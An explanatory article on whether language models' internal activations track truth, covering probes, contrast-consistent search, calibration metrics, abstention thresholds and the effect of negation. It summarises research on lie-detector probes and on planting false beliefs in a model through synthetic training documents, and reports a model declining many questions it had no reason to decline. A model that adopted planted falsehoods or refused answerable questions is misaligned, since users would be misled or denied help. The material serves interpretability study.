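# Do language models' internal signals track truth, and what do models do when they do not know?

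## What does it mean for a model's internal signal to track truth?

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. Its answers are often right, but its wrong answers tend to read just as fluently. Researchers have therefore looked for signals that separate true statements from false ones, or a model's right answers from its wrong ones. These signals might be found in the numbers a model computes internally, the probabilities it gives to words, or the confidence it reports when asked. A good signal could flag a doubtful answer, or let the model respond "I don't know" instead of inventing an answer.

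### From text to probabilities

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and swaps each token for a list of numbers. These lists then pass through a stack of layers. Within a layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, so that "bank" gets different numbers after "river" than after "savings". A small network then reworks each token's list on its own. As van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues explain in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, a layer does not replace the list it receives. It adds to it:

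$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the list of numbers after layer $\ell$, called the activation or hidden state, and $F_\ell$ is what that layer computes. Because layers add to the list, information from an early layer can survive to the end. Researchers can inspect the activation at any layer, usually with a probe, which is a simple classifier they train on activations to predict a property such as whether a statement is true.

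After the last layer, the model converts the activation at the final token into one score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns those scores into probabilities that sum to 1. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Researchers can also convert an intermediate layer's activation into scores the same way, to see which tokens rank highest at that point. This method is called the logit lens, and its results for early layers are often gibberish.

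Training rewards a model for predicting text well, even when the text is false, as in mistakes, novels and lies. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that a model might still track truth because doing so helps it predict well. They compare this to evolution, which selects for reproduction but produced humans who track the truth in some domains some of the time. This possibility makes a truth signal worth looking for, but does not show that one exists.

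### Four things a signal might follow

"Astronauts on the Moon can see the Great Wall of China with the naked eye" is a common misconception. The wall is only a few metres wide, which is too narrow to see from that distance. If a signal inside a model takes a high or low value when the model processes this claim, the signal could be tracking any of four things.

The signal might track whether the statement is true, in which case it should be low in every model because the statement is false. It might track whether the model treats the statement as true, meaning that the model relies on it when reasoning about related matters. It might track whether the model's own answer is right, and a model that answers "no" when asked about the wall is right even though the statement is false. Or it might track whether the text is plausible-sounding or widely believed, which this statement plainly is.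 Comparing a model that has learned the correction with one that has absorbed the myth would help separate the first two possibilities.

| What the signal follows | Model that learned the correction and answers "no" | Model that absorbed the myth and answers "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| The statement is true | low | low |
| The model treats it as true | low | high |
| The model's own answer is right | high | low |
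| The text is plausible or widely believed | high | high |

No two rows match, so the misconception can be used to distinguish the four. A statement like "Paris is the capital of France" can't be used this way because it is true and widely repeated, and almost any model treats it as true and answers correctly about it. A signal that does well on capital cities could be tracking any of the four.

The difference between what is true and what a model treats as true is clearest when researchers plant a false fact in the model. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) further trained the open model Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents that presupposed a false claim, for instance that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They trained a probe on ordinary general-knowledge statements and applied it to the planted ones. Except for the most absurd claims, the probe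 mostly classified the planted falsehood as true and the real fact as false, so its classifications followed the model's training rather than the facts.

A model can treat a claim as true to varying degrees. *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that a belief is defective if it is false, whereas an act of imagination is not. A model that writes a play in which astronauts wave at the Great Wall from space has made no mistake, so producing a claim is weak evidence that the model treats it as true. Slocum and colleagues also expect the model to use the claim in related tasks, maintain it when challenged, and represent it internally as it represents genuine knowledge. These tests can give conflicting results. A persuasive prompt was enough to flip their probe's classification of the claim, but prompted models often dropped the claim when someone argued against it.

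Another method of reading activations gave a different result for prompting. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) decoded the middle layers of Qwen3-8B into words and measured how strongly terms such as "false" and "wrong" appeared. When the prompt contained a false fact, these terms appeared well above the baseline in the original model. After training on thousands of other planted facts, the model processed a new false fact much like a true one. It is hard to say why the original models differ, because the experiments used different models and different methods of reading activations, and Slocum and colleagues had picked the most convincing of 20 prompts.

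It is just as easy to confuse truth with the model's own answer. If a researcher trains a probe only on cases where the model answers truthfully, the correct answer and the model's output are the same in every training example. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out that such data cannot show which of the two the probe has learned. The difference matters because a model may encode the correct answer while generating a wrong one, as *Not One Belief* (2026) notes in summarising earlier work. A model may also sincerely repeat a myth, which is inaccurate but not dishonest. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separates inaccuracy from dishonesty by first establishing what a model consistently answers across related questions and treating that as its belief.

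Plausibility is the hardest to rule out because true sentences tend to be more plausible than false ones. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) acknowledges that its truth probes may track coherence or likelihood. However, its probe for claims that people of a past era believed was nearly at right angles to the truth probe, so knowing a statement's position along one direction barely helps predict its position along the other. This is some evidence that the truth probe doesn't simply measure popularity, at least for historical beliefs.

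### Discrimination and calibration

Once a researcher has decided what the signal should follow, it can be good in two separate ways. Discrimination is how well the signal ranks right answers above wrong ones, or true statements above false ones. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the answers are right. For example, three quarters of all answers given at 75% confidence should be correct.

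Ten invented answers show the difference. Six are right and four are wrong, and two signals assign each answer a confidence.

| Answers | Outcome | Flat signal | Overconfident signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | right | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 6 | right | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| 7 | wrong | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| 8 to 10 | wrong | 0.60 | 0.75 |

The standard measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and perfect discrimination gives 1. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 right-wrong pairs. The flat signal ties on every pair, so its AUROC is 12/24 = 0.5. The overconfident signal ranks 23 pairs correctly and ties on one (answers 6 and 7), so its AUROC is 23.5/24, or about 0.98.

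For calibration, the usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts the N answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it, $n_b$:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

*Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) uses ten bins of equal width, which is a common choice. All the flat signal's answers fall in one bin, with confidence 0.60 and accuracy 6/10, so its ECE is 0. Its calibration is perfect, although it has no discrimination. The overconfident signal's answers fall in three bins, and its ECE is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.35 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.32. Its calibration is very poor, even though its discrimination is almost perfect.

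The Brier score takes both into account. It is the mean squared distance between the confidence c and the outcome y, where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (c_i - y_i)^2$$

The flat signal gets (6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6²)/10 = 0.24. The overconfident signal gets (5 × 0.05² + 0.15² + 0.85² + 3 × 0.75²)/10 = 0.2445. The scores are almost identical even though the signals fail in opposite ways, which is a good reason not to report the Brier score alone. Unlike ECE, the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its actual probability. A forecaster can get a perfect ECE while ignoring the question. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) simulated 100,000 cases, and a predictor that always gave the same value had perfect ECE, chance-level AUROC and a Brier score of 0.25.

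The overconfident signal is preferable to the flat one because it can be corrected. Replacing 0.95, 0.85 and 0.75 with 1, 0.5 and 0 keeps the answers in the same order, so AUROC is still 0.98, while ECE falls to 0 and the Brier score to 0.05. This example fits the correction to the same ten answers used to score it, whereas researchers fit it on separate questions. No such rescaling can fix the flat signal, because it holds no information about which answers are right. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, reaches the same conclusion from a pair of hypothetical models and complains that ECE "rewards the wrong model".

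Real models often resemble the overconfident signal in milder form. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, give the example of GPT-3.5 on multiple-choice questions, where its confidence distinguished correct from incorrect answers moderately well (AUROC 0.778) but was higher than its accuracy. TruthfulQA is a harder test because its questions invite popular false answers. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) found that 39% of answers were wrong on the half of TruthfulQA items where each model was most confident. On that same half, probes beat the models' own confidence by a median of 0.18 or 0.30 in AUROC, depending on the type of probe, so they were detecting more than the confidence visible in the output.

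None of these measures shows which of the four targets a signal tracks. AUROC compares the signal with whatever labels the researcher supplies. If the true statements in a dataset are also the popular ones, a signal that tracks popularity can score 0.98 just as one that tracks truth can.

### Unknown and unanswerable questions

So far every question has had a right answer that the model might give. Two other kinds of question call for "I don't know". An unknown question has an answer that this particular model does not have, such as the birthday of an obscure village mayor. An unanswerable question is one nobody could answer as put, such as "Why can astronauts on the Moon see the Great Wall?", which has a false premise. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives a more practical example, in which a dog's owner asks how much of a drug to give at 5 mg per kilogram but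 does not mention the dog's weight.

Researchers draw this distinction under various names. The survey *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) scores a query's answerability separately from the model's confidence in its response. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) divide unanswerable questions into those that leave something out, those whose accompanying text leaves something out, and those whose answer nobody knows. They could not establish whether activations distinguish the third kind from the other two. Kirichenko and colleagues use the label "answer unknown" for questions without any agreed answer, although these are unanswerable in the sense used here. They also include questions about events after a model's training, which have answers that the model does not know.

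A model that is good at answering questions is not necessarily good at recognizing which ones it cannot answer. On a set of medical exam questions, *Jev in Medicine* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol answered 94.6% of the answerable questions correctly but chose "I don't know or cannot answer" for only 8.6% of the questions where that was the correct option. The model had not been warned that some questions might be unanswerable. Such a warning may matter a good deal, because in earlier work with GPT-4o it raised the equivalent figure from 3.7% to around half.

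### Abstention in two steps

Abstention means declining to answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) describes it as two steps, based on research on human and animal decisions. The model forms a confidence in its answer, then compares that confidence with a threshold.

The threshold for answering should depend on the stakes. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one 0, and an abstention t points. A model with probability p of being right earns p points on average by answering, so it should answer exactly when p is greater than t. The threshold is the same if abstaining earns nothing and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer would lose 3 points and a correct one would earn 1.

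Either step can go wrong. With the flat signal above, a model must answer all ten questions or none of them, wherever the threshold lies. With the overconfident signal and a threshold of 0.8, it answers seven and gets six right. At a threshold of 0.5, it answers all ten, including the four it gets wrong, because its confidence never falls below 0.75. A fixed threshold therefore needs a signal with good calibration as well as good discrimination. A model could also have an excellent confidence signal and still answer everything because it never applies the threshold, and someone who sees only its answers could not tell which of these failures had occurred.

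To tell them apart, Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) under the scoring rule just described. At t = 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with the line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by only 0.8 percentage points. Moon then removed the first step by stating the probability that a candidate answer was correct and asking only whether to give it. On a scale where a strict rule-follower scores 1 and a model that ignores the threshold scores 0, the models averaged 0.037. These models were failing to compare the probability with the threshold, regardless of how accurate their own confidence was.

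Larger models do better, but still imperfectly. Kumaran and colleagues found that GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B abstained more when their confidence was low and when the instructed threshold was high. (They left out Llama 3.1 70B, which abstained on only 4% of questions when free to choose.) But Moon points out that in those results GPT-4o still declined 47% of the questions when told to abstain below 10% confidence. Each question had four options, so even a blind guess had a 25% chance of being right, and a model following the instruction had no reason to decline any.

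## How does a probe tell true statements from false ones?

A probe learns from examples. Researchers write statements that they know to be true or false, run them through a model and save the activations. They then fit the probe to some of these activations, without changing the model, and test it on the rest.

### Writing the statements

Each statement must be clearly true or false, and ideally the true and false statements should differ only in truth. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, built most of their statements from tables of facts. For example, the row for hydrogen gives the true statement "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", and using a number from another row gives the false statement "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". Their 6,084 sentences cover cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts.

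Swapping can still leave clues to which statements are true. China has many large cities, so many true statements about where a city is will end in "China". If researchers chose the false countries evenly from a list, a probe could score well just by learning that sentences ending in "China" tend to be true. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, avoided this by drawing each false country as often as it appears in the true statements. Their main sets contain 1,496 statements about cities, 354 about the meanings of Spanish words, and 1,980 comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". Other sets add "not" to these statements or join two of them with "and" or "or". In the "and" set, each half is independently true with probability 1/√2, or about 0.71, so the whole statement is true half the time.

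The link between truth and plausibility is harder to remove. For the city statements, truth had a 0.85 correlation with the log probability Llama 2 70B gave the statement. Adding "not" changes the correlation to −0.63, because "France" is still the most likely country after "The city of Paris is not in", even though it makes the statement false. A probe that works on both sets therefore can't just be measuring probability. Marks and Tegmark also made a control set of 10,000 non-factual texts that end in either the most likely token or the 100th most likely. Such controls matter because a probe's score has no fixed meaning until someone compares it with what simple features of the input already predict, as Garg (2026) argues in *How High Is 0.6?*.

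### Choosing a layer and a word

A probe usually reads the activation at just one token and one layer. The last token is a natural choice because each activation depends only on the current and earlier tokens, so activations before the last token can't carry information about the end of the statement. The best layer is less obvious. Azaria and Mitchell expected early layers to process low-level features of the text and the last layer to focus on the next token. They tested five of the 32 layers in both OPT-6.7b and Llama 2 7B, and found that layer 20 worked best in OPT-6.7b and layer 16 in Llama 2 7B.

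Marks and Tegmark looked for the activations that affect whether a model labels a statement true or false. They ran Llama 2 13B on "The city of Toronto is in Canada" and saved its activations. Then they ran it on "The city of Chicago is in Canada", swapping in one saved activation at a time, and measured how far each swap moved the model's output from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". One group of influential activations was at the end of the statement and its full stop. They trained their probes for this model on the layer 15 activations at the full stop.

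### Fitting the classifier

The commonest probe is logistic regression. It multiplies each number in the activation $x$ by a weight, adds the results and a constant $b$, and squeezes the total into a probability:

$$p(x) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The weights $w$ form a direction in activation space. Statements far along it get probabilities near 1, and statements far the other way get probabilities near 0. Training looks for the $w$ and $b$ that minimise the average loss over $N$ labelled statements, where $y_i$ is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one:

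$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \bigl[\,y_i \log p(x_i) + (1-y_i)\log(1-p(x_i))\,\bigr]$$

This loss is largest when the probe is confident and wrong.

Marks and Tegmark proposed a simpler probe that needs no such search. After centring the activations so that their overall mean is zero, they subtract the mean of the false statements from the mean of the true ones:

$$\theta = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}, \qquad p(x) = \sigma(\theta \cdot x)$$

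When the test statements come from the same dataset as the training statements, the probe uses $\Sigma^{-1}\theta$ instead of $\theta$. $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the activations spread around the mean of their own class.

An invented example with two numbers per activation shows why the correction helps. Suppose truth shifts a statement along the horizontal axis, while another feature, perhaps how famous the city is, shifts it along the diagonal. Four true statements have activations (5, 3), (3, −1), (1, 1) and (−1, −3). Four false ones have the opposite activations, (−5, −3), (−3, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, 3). The class means are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), so $\theta$ = (4, 0). The covariance matrix within each class has 5 on its diagonal and 4 elsewhere, so $\Sigma^{-1}\theta$ points along (5, −4). Logistic regression with no limit on the size of its weights converges to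 the direction (2, −1), which leaves the widest gap between the classes.

| True statement | Difference of means (4, 0) | With correction (5, −4) | Logistic regression (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 3) | 20 | 13 | 7 |
| (3, −1) | 12 | 19 | 7 |
| (1, 1) | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| (−1, −3) | −4 | 7 | 1 |

A positive score means "true". The false statements get the same scores with the signs reversed, so the plain difference of means classifies six of the eight statements correctly, and the other two probes classify all eight correctly. They do better because they tilt away from the diagonal, which reduces the influence of fame. But only the plain difference recovers how truth shifts the activations in this example.

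"The truth direction" can mean the direction that best separates true statements from false ones, which a researcher needs to classify statements. It can also mean the direction in which an activation would have to move to change from true to false, which a researcher needs to alter the model's behaviour. Schouten and Bloem (2025) draw this distinction in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*. The two directions can differ whenever another feature is not at right angles to truth.

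### What the early probes found

Azaria and Mitchell used a small neural network as their probe. They trained it on statements about five topics and tested it on the sixth, so that it could not succeed by learning facts specific to one topic. Half the statements were true, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. At the best layer, average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for Llama 2 7B. Llama's accuracy ranged from 69% on chemical elements to 92% on cities. These figures are slightly inflated because the best layer was chosen by its accuracy on the test topics.

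Two comparisons suggest that the probe used information in the model beyond the sentences' wording. The same kind of classifier was only 54% accurate when it used representations of the sentences from BERT, an older and smaller language model. Prompting OPT-6.7b to judge the statements, with a few labelled examples, was also 54% accurate. The probe's scores did not follow the probability of the sentence either. OPT-6.7b gave "The Earth is flat" almost 18,000 times the probability of "The world is round and rotates", but the probe scored the first 0.03 and the second 0.62.

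The probe did worse on text that the model had written itself, which is where a lie detector would be most useful. On 245 factual sentences generated by OPT-6.7b, about half of them true, the probe reached 64% accuracy at the best layer. It classified too many sentences as true, and Azaria and Mitchell suspected that it did so for anything plausible. Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to about 0.88, a value chosen using 30% of the sentences, increased accuracy on the rest to 71%. Poor calibration therefore explained part of the failure, but the probe also did not separate true sentences from false ones very well, with an AUROC of 0.76.

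Marks and Tegmark asked whether a direction learned from one subject would work on a very different one. They trained each probe on 80% of a dataset and tested it on the other 20%, or on all of another dataset. Probes trained only on number comparisons, both "larger than" and "smaller than", correctly classified over 95% of the statements about Spanish translations in Llama 2 13B and 70B. This held for logistic regression, difference of means and the unsupervised method described below. The two kinds of statement share little besides being true or false, so this is much stronger evidence that the probes track truth than a high score on more statements of the same kind.

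The control set makes it unlikely that the truth probes were only detecting probable text. Probes trained on it to tell likely endings from unlikely ones did well on the Spanish translations, where truth and probability were correlated, but worse than chance on some sets where the two conflicted.

The results also depended on model size. In Llama 2 7B, the number comparisons clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In the 13B model, true and false comparisons separated, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than". The two kinds of comparison shared a direction only in the 70B model. Marks and Tegmark suggest that smaller models represent features that correlate with truth in one dataset and with falsehood in another. One such feature might be "close association", since Paris and France are closely associated whether or not the sentence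 contains "not". Training a probe on statements together with their opposites stops it from relying on such a feature, and this improved transfer. Probes trained without negated statements often fail on them.

Marks and Tegmark also found that shifting activations along these directions changed the models' true-or-false judgments. But they chose simple, uncontroversial statements, so they acknowledge that they cannot separate "true" from "commonly believed". Good transfer between a few datasets also does not establish that a single direction covers all truth. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) find that models have both general and specialised truth directions.

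### Searching without labels

All of these probes depend on people knowing the answers, which is a problem if the aim is to learn what a model knows about questions that people cannot check. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to do without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Exactly one of the two is true, so the probabilities that a probe gives for each being true should sum to one. CCS uses this constraint without information about which text is true.

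The obvious difference between the texts is that one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". A probe could give every "Yes" text a 1 and every "No" text a 0, which would sum to one and be useless. To prevent this, Burns and colleagues subtract the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" activations, and do the same for "No". They then train a linear probe to minimise the sum of two terms, averaged over all pairs, where $p^+$ is the probability for the "Yes" text and $p^-$ for the "No" text:

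$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \bigl[p^+ - (1-p^-)\bigr]^2, \qquad L_{\text{confidence}} = \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

Each term penalises a trivial solution that minimises the other. A probe that always gives 0.5 is perfectly consistent, but its confidence loss is 0.25. A probe that always gives 0 has no confidence loss, but its consistency loss is 1. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a total loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. The method answers a question by averaging $p^+$ and $1-p^-$ and comparing the result with 0.5. The loss does not determine which end of the direction means "true", so in the tests Burns and colleagues used whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy.

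CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models and ten datasets, which included film reviews, topic classification and common-sense questions. This average leaves out a sixth model that had trained on most of the datasets. Reading the answer from the model's output probabilities gave 67.2%, after an adjustment to make the two answers equally common, and logistic regression with labels gave 83.7%. When wrongly answered questions were placed at the start of the prompt for UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, the accuracy of its own answers dropped from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. Such prompts mostly did not lower the other models' accuracy, so the evidence that CCS holds up when a model's answers get worse comes from one model.

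Burns and colleagues argued that few features of a language model other than truth would satisfy these conditions. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy them. For example, if half the questions end with the word "Banana" and half with "Shed", a probe could give the "Yes" text a 1 and the "No" text a 0 for "Shed" questions, and do the reverse for "Banana" questions. Every pair sums to one and contains a 0, so both losses are zero, even though the probe has learned which word ends the question, not which answer is correct.

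The theorem shows that such a solution exists, but not that training would find it, so Farquhar and colleagues tested whether it would, using film reviews and Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random, the CCS probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50%, while many of the probes identified the added word perfectly. In a more realistic version, they described Alice in the prompt as an expert whom everyone copies and added "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random. The probes then classified by Alice's opinion instead of the review. Farquhar and colleagues point out that this does not prove that the model represents Alice's beliefs, because the probe might only detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matches the one at the end of the text.

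Logistic regression with labels still worked well in their experiments, so the activations did contain the information about the review. The search without labels had picked up a more prominent feature instead. They also found that CCS made similar predictions to a method that ignores consistency and just takes the direction in which the paired activations differ most.

Schouten and Bloem's later analysis helps explain why. In Llama 2 7B, removing the confidence term cut average accuracy on the city statements from 99% to 70%. Besides ruling out the answer 0.5, that term pulls the probe towards directions in which the activations vary a lot. This works when the researcher has built the pairs so that truth is the main difference left. The probe was less reliable on four other datasets, where its average accuracy ranged from 48% to 85% and results usually varied with its random starting point.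 *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the texts, but the next most prominent one need not be knowledge.

The consistency condition is therefore a reasonable requirement for a truth signal but a poor way to identify one. Labels help researchers choose among the candidate signals, but they record what people believe is true, which may differ from what the model treats as true.

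### Why would predicting text produce a truth direction?

Herrmann and Levinstein suggested that tracking truth could help a model predict text. One reason it might, given by Azaria and Mitchell, is that what follows a statement can depend on whether the statement is true. After "The sun orbits the Earth", a text is more likely to mention a misconception than after "The Earth orbits the sun". *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) develops a related idea into a testable account, in which true statements tend to appear near other true statements and false ones near other false ones. A text that calls the Moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat, so a model that detects that the first claim is false can better predict the second.

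One test of whether false statements tend to appear together used 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event happened. Of the event mentions with a definite label, about 2.1% were marked as not having happened. Two mentions from the same article both had this label 0.09% of the time, about twice the 0.044% expected by chance. This is only indirect support, because an article that correctly reports that something did not happen is not making a false claim.

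The main experiment used artificial data. Each example has four tokens: a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute. "France's capital, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British" would be a true one. With probability $\rho$ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that has memorised the facts can check the first attribute and use the result to decide how confidently to predict the second. With a very large number of possible attributes, this saves on average

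$$H(\rho) = -\rho\log_2\rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

bits when predicting the second attribute. The saving is 1 bit if half the examples are true, but only about 0.08 bits if 99% are.

Ravfogel and colleagues worked out how a transformer with a single layer could do this. In a simplified form, attention to the first subject $x$ and attribute $y$ adds this to the activation:

$$\alpha\,(e_{g^{-1}(y)} - e_x) + \beta\,(u_{g(x)} - u_y)$$

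Here $g(x)$ is the correct attribute for $x$, and $g^{-1}(y)$ is the subject that $y$ belongs to. The vectors $e$ represent input tokens, the vectors $u$ raise the scores of output tokens, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive numbers. If the statement is true, then $y = g(x)$ and both brackets are zero. If it is false, the terms in the brackets don't cancel, and the activation is longer. The model then rescales every activation to the same length, a standard step called normalisation. This shrinks a long activation more than a short one, so everything else in the activation ends up larger after a true statement. As a result, the model predicts the second attribute more confidently, and a linear probe can detect the difference.

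A one-layer model trained with 512 subjects and $\rho$ = 0.99 learned in two phases. Within 1,000 batches it had memorised the facts, and it predicted the correct second attribute even in false examples, where the attribute was random. A linear probe began to separate true from false only after about 7,500 batches. At roughly the same time, the model became less confident on the false examples. The same sequence appeared in small transformers of two to nine layers trained on pairs of ordinary English sentences that were either both true or both false.

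Pretrained models fit parts of this account. In Llama 3 8B, the correct completion of a factual sentence was 4.55 times less probable after two false sentences than after true ones, which suggests that the model adjusts its predictions to the truth of the preceding text. Ravfogel and colleagues also tested saved versions of Pythia-6.9B from different points in its training, measuring how often it completed a fact correctly and how well a probe could classify the preceding statements as true or false.

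| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 0.67 |
| 40,000 | 72.7% | 0.76 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.83 |

Memorisation rose faster than the truth signal, as in the artificial data, but the signal was already growing long before memorisation levelled off. A suggested explanation is that new facts keep appearing in a real model's training data. There was also no evidence that normalisation creates the signal in Pythia, where it builds up gradually over many layers. The results support the idea that training a model to predict text rewards it for tracking truth, but a large model probably does so by a different mechanism from the one-layer model.

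In the artificial data, the "true" attribute is the one that most often follows a subject. If large models learn in a similar way, their truth direction should reflect what their training text usually states. A probe could then classify a myth as true if it appears in that text far more often than its correction, as with the claim that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon.

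## Does a truth direction carry over to new kinds of statement?

A probe that tracks truth should work on kinds of statement it wasn't trained on. One of the easiest tests is to add the word "not". Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probe for LLaMA 30B. They trained it on affirmative statements and tested it on sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

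| Test statements | Training statements | Layer 60 | Layer 56 | Layer 52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | Affirmative, other topics | 83% | 82% | 81% |
| Negated scientific facts | Affirmative, other topics | 41% | 37% | 37% |
| Negated scientific facts | Affirmative, all topics, plus 550 negated statements about companies | 53% | 57% | 60% |

About half the negated statements are true, so an accuracy of 37% is worse than guessing, and reversing the probe's answers would give 63%. The probe's scores must reflect something that correlates with truth in affirmative sentences and with falsehood in negated ones. This effect was weaker for negated statements about companies, where accuracy ranged from 43% to 56%.

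Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probe had learned a feature that coincides with truth only in data like the training set. They suggested that this feature might be "true and contains no negation" or "true and commonly believed", among other possibilities. They also tried CCS, the method that needs no labels, on pairs made of a sentence and its negation. Its loss was low, but its accuracy was only 50% to 57%. At the last layer it gave affirmative sentences an average probability of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, so it had mostly learned to detect "not". Subtracting the average activations should have hidden this difference, but the probe was a small neural network, which can detect differences that remain after the averages match.

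A reversal like this can come from wording alone. Garg trained classifiers on only the words of statements, not on activations. One trained on affirmative city statements was 35% accurate on negated ones. Another, trained on "larger than" comparisons, got every "smaller than" comparison wrong, because a large first number makes a "larger than" statement true and a "smaller than" statement false. On the same transfer, Marks and Tegmark's difference-of-means probes were 7% accurate in Llama 2 13B and 55% accurate in the 70B model. The 55% is near chance but far above the 0% from wording alone.

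### A direction that flips with "not"

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the reversal with two directions. They approximate the activation of a statement as

$$a \approx \mu + \tau\,t_G + \tau p\,t_P$$

Here $\mu$ is the average activation for the dataset, $\tau$ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p$ is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction $t_G$ always points from false to true. The polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$ points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones.

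The product $\tau p$ is +1 if the statement would be true without any "not", and −1 if it would be false. For example, "The city of Paris is not in Australia" is true, but its $\tau p$ is −1 because "The city of Paris is in Australia" is false. The component along $t_P$ therefore tracks the truth of the statement with any "not" removed.

Now suppose a researcher trains a difference-of-means probe on affirmative statements only. The true ones average $\mu + t_G + t_P$ and the false ones $\mu - t_G - t_P$, so the probe is $\theta = 2(t_G + t_P)$. After subtracting $\mu$, its score for any statement is

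$$\theta \cdot (a-\mu) = 2\tau\,(t_G + t_P)\cdot(t_G + p\,t_P)$$

For an affirmative statement this equals $2\tau\|t_G+t_P\|^2$, which always has the right sign. For a negated one, the cross terms cancel and leave

$$2\tau\left(\|t_G\|^2 - \|t_P\|^2\right)$$

If $t_P$ is longer than $t_G$, the bracket is negative and the probe labels true statements false and false ones true. If the two vectors are equally long, the score is zero and the probe can't separate true statements from false ones. This holds even if the two directions aren't at right angles. A logistic regression probe with weights $w$ reverses its labels in the same way when $w \cdot t_P$ exceeds $w \cdot t_G$.

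For example, let $t_G$ = (1, 0), $t_P$ = (0, 2) and $\mu$ = (0, 0).

| Statement | Activation | Score, trained on affirmative statements | Score, trained on both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative, true | (1, 2) | 10 | 2 |
| Affirmative, false | (−1, −2) | −10 | −2 |
| Negated, true | (1, −2) | −6 | 2 |
| Negated, false | (−1, 2) | 6 | −2 |

Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements makes the $t_P$ terms cancel, leaving $\theta = 2t_G$ = (2, 0), which classifies all four correctly. A lack of balance may also explain why Levinstein and Herrmann's extra training helped so little, since negated sentences made up only about 3% of that training set, far too few for the terms to cancel. However, their probe was a neural network, and the algebra describes only linear probes.

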